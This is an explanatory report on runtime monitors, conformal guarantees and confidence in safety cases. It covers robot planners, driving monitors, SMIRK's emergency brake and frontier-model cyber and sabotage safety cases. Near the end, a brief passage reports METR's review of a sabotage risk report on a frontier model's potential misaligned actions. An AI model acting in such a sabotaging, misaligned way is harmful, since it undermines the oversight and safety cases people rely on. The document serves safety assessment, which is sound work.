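Later work has tried to reduce how often the planner asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) started with a small language model that was so confidently wrong that its sets listed all six possible actions at every step, so it reached 100% coverage by always asking. Ordinary fine-tuning cut requests for help to 12.7% of steps, and adding a penalty for sets with more than one action cut them to 9.7%. Coverage was 98.7% after either kind of training, above the 95% target. Most of the improvement came from having a better planner, and even then only about half of the missions finished without any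 help.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the gap between a correct plan and a completed task, calling it unrealistic to assume that the robot can always execute the chosen plan. Its system samples several movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a model choose among descriptions of those outcomes, with the added option that none of the movements would work. If only that option remains in the prediction set, the robot asks a person to demonstrate the movement instead of asking what the person meant.

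The most direct approach is to calibrate on completed tasks. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, run a simulated robot arm on held-out tasks with each candidate threshold and count the failures. If $F$ of $N$ tasks fail and the highest acceptable failure rate is $\epsilon$, they calculate

$$p=\Pr(B\le F),\qquad B\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\epsilon).$$

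A small $p$ means so few failures would be surprising if the true rate were as high as $\epsilon$. With $F=0$, $N=3000$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, $p$ is the 5% calculated earlier. The procedure tests $K$ thresholds, so each has to pass at $\delta/K$ to keep the total chance of a false approval below $\delta$. It then selects the least demanding threshold that passes.

The arm met its target in 11 of 12 settings, requesting that an expert policy take over at 14% to 66% of decisions. The targets were modest, at 35% to 80% success. Liu and colleagues also tested one of the three robot models with equally frequent requests made at random moments, a control that the truck experiments lacked. Using the learned uncertainty score to time the requests raised average success from 65.5% to 72.0%.

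Some current guarantees are looser still. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 500 episodes to calibrate a robot that searches buildings for objects, with a permitted risk of 30% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. The guarantee is that the threshold will not discard a good route, which is weaker than a guarantee that the robot will find the object. The calibration episodes for the real robot came from a simulator set up to resemble it, so anyone relying on the guarantee has to defend the assumption that simulated and real episodes are exchangeable.

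### Driving monitors when conditions change

When roads change, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old calibration cases. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta et al., 2025) compares three conformal methods on two simulated cars, one driving through a square of corridors and one racing among other cars. A monitor predicts the car's path over the next five time steps and calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest distance to any obstacle minus the minimum safe distance. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error, which the conformal method sets with a target of 90% coverage.

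| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | At least 90% coverage, averaged over cases |
| Robust conformal | The shift stays within a stated limit, which must be below the 10% error target | At least 90% coverage for any shift within the limit |
| Adaptive conformal | Nothing about the data, but the true outcome has to arrive after each prediction | Coverage approaches 90% over a long run |

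Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts its working error rate $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. With the study's settings of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the allowance, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss.

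The proof holds under any shift, but its bound tightens slowly. After $T$ predictions, it guarantees average coverage of at least $1-\alpha-(\alpha+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$. That is 79.5% for 200 predictions, about the longest run in the corridors, and the bound comes within one percentage point of the target only after 2,100 predictions. Because the guarantee covers only the average over time, a monitor could meet it while being right on every straight and wrong at every sharp corner.

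Plain conformal prediction reached 92% coverage in the corridors under familiar conditions and 72% with the heaviest sensor noise. For the race car, it fell from 83% with one other car on the track to 64% with five. The adaptive method stayed within its theoretical bounds. The robust method did much worse than the plain one, covering 36% to 52% across all settings. Lin and colleagues explain that the shift was larger than the robust method allows even under familiar conditions, where the estimated distance between old and new scores was 0.14 and 0.16 for the two cars. This explains why the guarantee failed, but not why the robust method covered less than the plain one when it is supposed to use a wider allowance. The results are good evidence that a bound on shift is hard to justify, but weaker evidence about how robust methods perform in general.

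Covering the margin is still different from warning of collisions, so the table below reports recall, the share of real violations of the safe distance that the monitor predicted, and precision, the share of its alarms that were justified.

| Monitor | Corridor car, 5 of 21 laser beams missing: recall / precision | Race car, 5 other cars: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no allowance | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
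| Plain conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

With laser beams missing, the adaptive monitor failed to detect 44% of the violations. A monitor can miss this many and still keep its coverage, because violations take up a small part of the driving time. Retraining the path predictor on recorded runs where it had made large errors raised recall to 0.94 and the average warning from 3.11 steps to 4.75. But retraining had already exposed the predictor to the new conditions, so these figures do not measure performance on a first encounter with them. The study also assumes that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, which no real car has.

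### Deleting doubtful claims from a chatbot's answer

A chatbot has no short list of possible answers from which to build a prediction set. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) instead makes the answer vaguer. Software splits the answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those that score below a threshold. Each calibration question has a lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true, and a conformal quantile of these thresholds is used for new questions. With a 10% error target, at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claim.

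An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal filtering on short biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions, with reference texts supplied. At high factuality targets, the filter often left empty or useless answers. The paper therefore recommends reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims still answer the question.

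They also broke exchangeability on purpose. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from a smaller model, factuality could fall below the target, with a large drop in mathematics. With only 50 calibration examples, chance alone moves the result by about four points at a 90% target, so small shortfalls are weak evidence. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones lowered factuality sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data as well restored it to the target, but many more answers came out empty because the scores did not separate the planted claims from the true ones.

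Better scores would help, and they need not require much computation. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead changes the generation step, steering the model towards answers whose claims score well. This method kept factuality at the target and produced more useful answers than deleting claims did, especially where claims depend on one another, as in a proof where deleting the second line can make the third useless.

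### The sentence a safety case may write

Conformal prediction supports the coverage claim but adds no support for the detection claim. A photograph of a sign that isn't on the network's list can still produce a prediction set with a single confident, wrong entry.

The wording of the coverage claim has to rule out the misreadings that the robots and cars exposed. It names the model version, because any change to the model can alter the scores. Liu and colleagues recalibrate on fresh tasks each time their robot's memory grows, and divide the permitted chance of error among the rounds. The claim also names the population and what counts as success, so that nobody reads a correct plan as a completed task. Next to it, the developers should report how large the sets are or how often the system asks for help, along with their evidence that cases in use will come from the same population. For the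 sign reader with 999 calibration photographs, the safety case may then write:

> "With 95% confidence over the random choice of the 999 calibration photographs, this model version's prediction sets, at this fixed threshold, contain the correct sign for at least 88% of new photographs drawn independently from the same population. This bound applies to the average over that population, not to every photograph or driving condition."

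## Two published safety arguments that rely on a runtime monitor

A coverage statement like the one for the sign reader is a single piece of evidence. It is easier to judge how much a monitor's score can add to a whole safety case when the full case is written out. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first fully open safety case for a machine-learning component in a driver-assistance system.

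### An emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads. It exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. It decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. Radar detects an object. If the car would hit it within four seconds at their current speeds, the software passes on the latest camera image.
2. A neural network called YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, searches the image for pedestrians. It draws a box around anything to which it gives a confidence of at least 0.448.
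3. An anomaly detector examines the contents of the box and rejects them if they look unlike the training images.
4. If the box passes, a few rules check that the result is physically plausible (pedestrians don't fly), and the car brakes at full power.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Engineers trained it on the same simulated images as the camera detector, so it should rebuild pedestrians accurately and other objects poorly. For an image with $d$ pixel values $x_i$, rebuilt as $\hat x_i$, its score is the mean squared error

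$$e(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2.$$

If the score exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and leaves the braking to the driver. It keeps ignoring that object even if the object looks normal in later images.

The safety case covers only very easy conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in daylight and good weather, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

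Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for something harmless, such as a traffic cone, which they call ghost braking. They consider this potentially fatal too, because the driver cannot counteract it. The anomaly detector protects only against ghost braking, since it can only cancel the brakes. It makes the other hazard worse whenever it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian.

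### What the case claims for the anomaly detector

The argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components, which prescribes 34 documents and other artefacts. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the stated conditions. The anomaly detector supports the requirement that the component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". In the deployment part of the argument, the detector is also evidence that the system checks for erroneous inputs and responds to them acceptably. The system responds by leaving the driving to the driver, which is acceptable for a system that only assists a driver, but a driverless car would need a different fallback.

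SMIRK's safety case makes a claim about detection but not about calibration, so it doesn't rely on the camera detector's confidence being accurate. The engineers chose the confidence threshold of 0.448 because it kept false detections on validation images down to 0.1%, and nobody claims that 44.8% of the boxes with that confidence contain a pedestrian. The autoencoder's score comes from pixel errors and doesn't use the detector's confidence.

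The monitor is still not fully independent, even with a separate score, because the autoencoder uses the same camera and training images as the camera detector and examines only the box that the detector has drawn. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That showed promise for noticing nightfall or fog, but a strange object on the road changed the score too little. In the final design, the autoencoder never examines a pedestrian whom the camera detector misses, so the hazard that the team rated as more severe has no monitor.

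### A safer average and one pedestrian who fares worse

Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on three simulated people who were not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The test images also included cubes and pyramids as unfamiliar objects.

| Requirement | Limit in the results | Camera detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
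| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The camera detector alone produces too many false detections, so SMIRK cannot meet its requirements without the monitor. The monitor removed 307 of the 330 false detections within 80 metres, including all those caused by geometric shapes. Most of the remaining 23 were poorly fitted boxes around real people, for whom braking would still be correct.

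In exchange, the number of images within 50 metres in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. The published tables show that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker. He appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so his miss rate was roughly 9%, above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate was well below it. For children, whom Borg and colleagues call the most troublesome group, the rate was 0.8%. A likely reason is that the worker's clothes differ most from those in the training images, in which case the anomaly detector was working as designed. The result is a defeater for the claim that SMIRK meets another of its requirements, to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

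The written requirement for the last row of the table is that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% of runs to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of runs fail, so SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement.

Tests of the whole system went better. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, the car began braking at the first possible moment. It still hit the pedestrian twice, both times because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. In 13 further scenarios with shapes, it never braked for them. Small random changes to the scenarios made no difference. But even if the 25 pedestrian scenarios had been drawn at random from the permitted conditions, braking on time in all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence.

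The evidence about unfamiliar objects is even weaker. Borg and colleagues say animals and traffic cones might cause ghost braking, but they tested spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. They acknowledge that their examples of non-pedestrians have little variety, because a simulated scene contains only what somebody puts in it. The false detections of shapes in the final test were pyramids, and pyramids crossed the road in only 20 simulated runs. Catching all of them supports a miss rate below 14% for pyramids, if the runs count as independent, but is little evidence about deer. The anomaly detector was also unreliable at close range, so the engineers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

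A conformal threshold could limit how often the monitor rejects pedestrians like those in a calibration set, but it could not guarantee anything about a deer, or about a worker whose clothes did not appear in that set.

### A grid with one unknown obstacle

*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of monitor, built at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10 by 10 grid and has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The researchers trained an ensemble of agents, each for a million steps, among randomly placed obstacles of a known kind. They then added one obstacle that the agents had never seen.

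The ensemble in the truck experiments compared its members' value estimates. The Fraunhofer monitor needs only the action that each member would choose, so it also works when the values are inaccessible. If $n_a$ members choose action $a$, and $\bar n$ is the average of these counts over the $A$ available actions, the action count variance is

$$\mathrm{ACV}=\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a}(n_a-\bar n)^2.$$

A higher ACV means more agreement among the members, the reverse of most uncertainty scores. For example, if there are eight members and all of them choose "up", the counts are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the ACV is 12. If two members choose each direction, the ACV is 0.

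However, disagreement can be harmless. When the goal lies diagonally ahead, going up first is as good as going right first, because the agent cannot move diagonally. Well-trained members may then split four to four, which gives an ACV of 4 and could be mistaken for ignorance. In the experiments, whole diagonals of the grid appeared uncertain for this reason, although their squares were no more dangerous than others.

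To correct for this, Eilers and colleagues replace the unknown obstacle with a known one, recalculate the ACV, and subtract the original ACV from the new one. Disagreement caused by equally good routes is present with either obstacle, so it cancels out. The monitor raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The invented votes below show how this works with eight members.

| Situation | Votes (up, right, down, left) | Votes in familiar counterpart | Difference in ACV |
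|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good routes | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Members confused by the unknown obstacle | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 12 − 0 = 12 |
| Members confused where two routes were equally good | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| All members walk into the unknown obstacle | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 12 − 12 = 0 |

The third row shows that the correction makes the monitor less sensitive where two routes are equally good, because the difference can never exceed the counterpart's ACV. An alarm threshold of 6 would miss this case. The last row shows a more serious failure, in which every member would step to the right around a known obstacle but goes straight ahead and hits the unknown one. The monitor raises no alarm about this change because the ACV measures only how concentrated the votes are.

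The method also requires knowing which object to replace. The researchers knew this in the experiment because they had placed the unknown obstacle themselves. A robot in a warehouse would first have to detect that an object is unfamiliar, which is the problem the monitor is supposed to solve. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable counterpart to future work.

### From a miss rate to an argument

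To get figures for the safety argument, they tried every position of the agent and the unknown obstacle, and counted an error when a set share of the members would step onto the obstacle next. They assumed that the agent always finds a safe alternative after an alarm. They tuned the two monitors to similar false-alarm rates so that their misses could be compared.

| Monitor | Collisions without a warning | False alarms |
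|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 per 1,000 | none |
| Action count variance | 3.9 per 1,000 | 11.5% |
| Difference from the familiar counterpart | 2.5 per 1,000 | 11.2% |

Comparing with the counterpart reduced misses by a factor of about 1.6 relative to the plain version and about 17 relative to no monitor. The paper's text gives factors of 1.75 and 20, which its table does not support. Most of the benefit comes from having an ensemble monitor at all. An agent that stops or detours unnecessarily in one situation out of nine would be tiresome in practice, and Eilers and colleagues plan to reduce the false alarms.

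The argument's top claim is that the remaining risk of hitting an obstacle is low enough. To support it, the argument lists the possible causes of errors and then the measures against them, including the monitor. Eilers and colleagues describe developing the argument in rounds. Without a monitor the claim may fail, so they add one. If the claim then requires fewer than 3 misses per 1,000, the plain monitor is not good enough, but adding the comparison with a counterpart meets the requirement. The limit of 3 is only an example and is not based on a hazard analysis. A real safety case would have to set the limit before anyone had seen the results.

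They sort the possible defeaters by the part of the argument each one attacks:

- The context could be wrong, because the description of the environment is incomplete or the agent's perception works less well than assumed.
- The test results could be too weak as evidence, because tests cannot cover situations that nobody has thought of.
- The inference could fail, because the list of causes of error leaves one out.

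The experiments resolve none of these questions for a realistic system, and Eilers and colleagues say that more realistic applications need further study before such evidence could support certification. The paper is more useful as a template for an argument than as evidence that this kind of monitor is safe.

### Three undetected errors in ten thousand

A monitor's contribution to safety depends on three quantities. Let $U$ mean that an input is unfamiliar, $E$ that the model's output on it is wrong, and $M$ that the monitor stays silent. The rate of undetected errors on unfamiliar inputs is then

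$$P(U\wedge E\wedge M)=P(U)\times P(E\mid U)\times P(M\mid E,U).$$

If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the model gets 30% of those wrong, and the monitor misses 10% of the errors, then the rate of undetected errors is $0.01\times0.3\times0.1=0.0003$, or 3 in 10,000. A car that makes 20 such decisions a day would have an undetected error about once every 170 days.

The last factor is the monitor's miss rate on the model's errors, but most published tests measure the miss rate on unfamiliar inputs in general. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and 30 of those lead to errors. A monitor that flags 90 of the 100 has a miss rate of 10% on unfamiliar inputs. If the ten it misses are a typical mixture, three of them lead to errors, and using 10% as the last factor gives the right result of 3 undetected errors in 10,000 inputs. With the same 90% detection rate, however, the true figure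 could be 10 in 10,000 if all ten lead to errors, or zero if the model handles all ten correctly.

A monitor can plausibly miss a model's error whenever both have learned from the same examples. An input that resembles the monitor's training data probably resembles the model's too, so the model answers confidently and the monitor doesn't flag it. A scarecrow in the road would be a hard case for SMIRK because the camera detector may classify it as a person and the autoencoder may reconstruct it as well as it reconstructs a person. In the gridworld, the monitor relies on disagreement among the agents' own votes, so it can't detect an error that all the agents share. Eilers and colleagues call their monitor an external observer, and it is external to any single agent, but it still depends on the training that all the agents went through.

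If the monitor tends to miss the inputs that the model gets wrong, multiplying by 10% is invalid, and every claim that depends on it fails too. In the worst case, the monitor flags none of the 30 errors. The rate of unflagged errors is then 30 in 10,000, the same as with no monitor, even if it flags all 70 unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right.

Eilers and colleagues do measure how often the monitor misses the agents' errors, which is a strength of their experiment. The monitor missed 2.45 of every 41.6 collisions, or about 6%, and this figure already includes the effect of shared errors for the one unknown obstacle they tested. A different obstacle could cause more of the agents to make the same error. The rate of 2.45 per 1,000 also comes from scenes that always contain an unknown obstacle. If only 1% of scenes had one, the rate would be about 2 in 100,000, but a gridworld experiment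 can't establish how often unknown obstacles occur in practice.

The relevant miss rate is the share of the model's errors that the monitor misses. Measuring it takes more data than measuring how well the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, because only the inputs the model gets wrong count. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of errors, engineers need to test it on at least 29 independent errors, and it has to catch all of them. Collecting 29 errors takes about 100 unfamiliar inputs if the model gets 30% of them wrong, and about 2,900 if it gets 1% wrong.

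Engineers can reduce the dependence between model and monitor, for example by giving the monitor a different sensor or separately collected training data. Radar has a similar role in SMIRK, where the car brakes for a pedestrian only if the radar has also detected an object. This check can't rule out a scarecrow, which is a real object, and it depends on the quality of the simulated radar. All the shapes in SMIRK's tests had the same simple radar signature, which Borg and colleagues list as a threat to their results.

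The model can also make errors on familiar inputs, and a monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs would catch almost none of them. If the model gets 0.1% of its familiar inputs wrong, that adds about 10 errors in 10,000 inputs, three times as many as the monitor misses in the original example.

### What the standards ask for

Borg and colleagues used the 2021 version of AMLAS, in which developers log the erroneous outputs they can predict and argue that the system monitors for them. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues present a revised version in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). It requires developers to log their deployment assumptions, including the inputs the component is likely to receive, and to have a strategy for detecting when it operates outside its safe scope. While the system runs, monitors should check that the component meets its safety requirements.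 If it doesn't, the system has to recover, for instance by switching to another component.

SMIRK shows why that is hard to do. A car cannot check directly whether it has just overlooked a pedestrian, so it needs a substitute such as an anomaly score. AMLAS does not specify how accurate the substitute has to be, and Paterson and colleagues list developing suitable monitoring mechanisms as an open question. They also designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. One medical team has applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, but adapting it to agents like the one in the gridworld is still future work.

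For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It has sections on deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty, on technical safety measures during operation, and on re-evaluating the assurance argument periodically. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a learned monitor such as SMIRK's autoencoder in its own right. The document focuses on principles for building an argument because, according to ISO, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed product or process requirements.

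*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the document to a system that reads road signs. Developers have to argue that their chosen safety measures are effective. They also have to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI meets its requirements for only some of its possible inputs. In the example, a processing step before the network could reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and a rejection could put the car into a safe state. An advantage of this check is that it doesn't depend on what the network has learned, but it would let through a sharp, well-lit picture of an unknown sign.

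The most specific document on uncertainty is DIN SPEC 92005 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), from the German standards institute DIN. It gives requirements and recommendations on calibration, overconfidence, statistical confidence and how uncertainty estimates fit into the rest of a system. It treats runtime monitoring and out-of-distribution detection as separate applications, which is consistent with evidence that a score can do well at one task and badly at another. Its worked examples are a drone that has to find its landing pad and, again, a traffic sign recognition system.

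An international counterpart to the German document is in preparation. BSI proposed it, under the title *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, on the grounds that existing AI standards do not treat the subject in detail. The proposal has the same structure as the German document and presents good uncertainty estimates as a way to improve runtime monitoring when the training data cannot represent every situation in use. DIN lists a joint working group on functional safety and AI as the responsible committee and 6 August 2024 as the project's start date. ISO/IEC lists the project under the same title with the same date and classes the planned document as a technical specification.

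## How sure an assessor can be of a safety case for a frontier model

Nobody has data on how often frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, cause the harms people fear most, because most of those harms have never happened. This makes them harder to assess than a simulated car, where engineers can count how often it fails to detect a pedestrian. An assessor still has to decide how strongly to believe a frontier model's safety case, and some researchers have tried to put a number on that belief.

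### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce applied the Assurance 2.0 method to an existing template for a case about cyberattacks. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It has two subclaims:

- The system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
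- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

This is an inability argument, in which the model is safe because it lacks the skill to do the harm. A control argument would instead rely on safeguards to stop a model that has the skill, and a trustworthiness argument would rely on the model not misusing that skill. An inability argument holds only for a limited time, because developers keep making models more capable.

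Under Assurance 2.0, an assessor first checks whether the argument is logically sound and complete, and whether anyone has searched it for defeaters. Probabilities make sense only after those checks. The claim itself may contain one, such as "the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is at most 0.1%", and the assessor also has a degree of confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the 95% reliability of a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20.

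For severe harms, doubt about a safety case's argument can easily matter more than the risk stated in its claim. If an assessor is 95% sure that the yearly chance of severe harm is at most 0.1%, and knows nothing about the chance if the argument is wrong, the overall chance could be as high as $0.95\times0.001+0.05\times1$, or about 5.1%.

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method to estimate probabilities for the lowest-level parts of the argument. In this method, experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. Language models played all the experts, so the procedure is easy to repeat and its reasoning can be inspected. But the estimates can still be badly calibrated. They are verbalized confidences, with all the weaknesses of such self-reports, and leading models tend to fail on the same questions, so a panel of them may agree on a wrong figure.

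### Seven components, each almost certain

The study combined the probabilities in two ways. Let $p_i$ be the assessor's confidence in component $i$ of an argument that needs all $n$ components to hold. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubts, and the "product" method multiplies the confidences:

$$C_{\text{sum}}=1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),\qquad C_{\text{product}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

Barrett and colleagues used a seven-component fragment of the cyber case. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component by either method. The table also includes two lower confidence levels, and its last column covers the situation where a single doubt would defeat all seven components.

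| Confidence in each component | Sum of doubts | Product | One shared doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.3% |

Multiplying the confidence in each component gives the correct total only if the components are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from one gives a lower limit on total confidence however the components depend on one another, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. Shared doubts therefore help this kind of argument. For example, both cyber subclaims could fail because testers never drew out the model's full ability, and counting that doubt twice overstates the total doubt.

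The effect reverses when an argument offers several alternative reasons for one claim. Suppose either of two arguments would be enough, and the assessor has 95% confidence in each. If their flaws are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both fail, so the assessor can have at least 99.75% confidence in the claim. If both depend on the same tests, the figure may be no higher than 95%. Barrett and colleagues assumed that their components were independent and all necessary, and they suggest that diverse arguments for a single claim might give higher confidence. An assessor who relies on this has to check that the arguments are diverse.

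They conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, especially for judgements about the future, such as what attackers will manage to do with a model. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, and they leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms demand. They still recommend the exercise because it improves the safety case by making developers list their doubts and decide which to tackle first. That order depends on how much each doubt would reduce confidence or damage the logic, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also want people outside the company to search for defeaters.

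### Two different kinds of 99%

Suppose a company makes 1,000 software changes a year and uses a language model to approve them. For each one, the model outputs 99% confidence that the change is safe. The safety case claims that at most one unsafe change will go live per year.

If a model rates each of 1,000 changes as 99% likely to be safe, about ten will be unsafe even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If the errors are independent, the chance that at most one change is unsafe is about 0.05%, so a safety claim that allows only one is almost certainly false.

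An assessor needs further premises to get from the model's figure to confidence in the claim. The model must be calibrated on the changes this company will make, "safe" must mean the same in the model's instructions as in the claim, and something else must catch most of the model's errors. If a human reviewer stops 99% of the unsafe changes that the model approves, the expected number that get through falls to 0.1 a year, and the chance of at most one in a year rises to 99.5%, again assuming independence.

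That 99.5% holds only if the premises are true. If the assessor is 95% sure that all of them are, the case supports about 94.5% confidence ($0.95\times0.995$). To reach 99%, the assessor must be about 99.5% sure of the premises. A model's stated confidence can't justify that, because it refers to a software change, while the premises are about the model, the reviewer and the company.

If people thoroughly check every change themselves, an assessor could be 99% sure of the safety claim even when the model's stated confidence never exceeds 60%.

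### What a clean record adds

A record of use without failures can raise an assessor's confidence. For example, 3,000 independent trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A Bayesian assessor also uses what she believed beforehand, multiplying her prior over the failure rate $p$ by $(1-p)^n$, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure.

Choosing the prior is the hard part. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) calls it questionable to assume any particular family of curves for the prior when a safety-critical system has little or no failure data. Conservative Bayesian inference, originally a method for safety-critical software, needs only a statement that the assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, gives the example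 of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit the statement.

Suppose the system then completes 3,000 runs without a failure. The most pessimistic prior puts 80% of the probability at the 1-in-1,000 limit and the other 20% barely above it. Both rates would produce a clean record almost equally often, so confidence in the limit stays at 80%. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, confidence in the same limit would rise from 0.1% to 95%. That increase depends on the prior's shape near zero, and the assessor may have no evidence for that shape.

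The clean record is more useful for a looser limit. For the claim that the rate is at most 1 in 500, the pessimistic prior moves the 20% to just above that rate, and the confidence becomes

$$\frac{0.8\times0.999^{3000}}{0.8\times0.999^{3000}+0.2\times0.998^{3000}}\approx0.988.$$

3,000 runs raise confidence in the looser limit from 80% to 98.8%. The calculation assumes the runs are independent, nobody changes the system in the meantime and somebody would notice a failure.

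METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several subclaims weak. It was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is sensible supplementary evidence, but a few weeks cannot establish a very low rate of catastrophe, and ordinary use may not include the situations in which a model would cause one.

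### When something does go wrong

Ordinary Bayesian counting responds slowly to a failure after a long good record. In one simulation, a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With a uniform prior, its expected success rate is $2335/2442$, or 95.6%. One more miss lowers that rate by only 0.04 percentage points.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, wanted confidence to fall faster. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

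$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

For the cone detector, this gives 0.956, 0.043 and 0.001. The researchers then add some uncertainty by hand because they don't know how good the test data are.

While the car drives, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each frame. If the share exceeds a threshold, the frame counts as a violation. Periods without violations gradually raise confidence in the claim about the detector. A violation immediately lowers that confidence by moving belief to disbelief, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

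Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately depart from Bayes' rule to get this fast reaction. The resulting number can help engineers decide when to stop and investigate, but an assessor should be wary of putting it into the product formula as if it were an ordinary posterior probability. The monitor also needs the cones' true positions. A simulator provides them, but on a real road someone would have to get them another way.

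### One failure rate or many

A single rate can hide the conditions in which a system fails. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. They tested the method on a network that finds people in driving photographs.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
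| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
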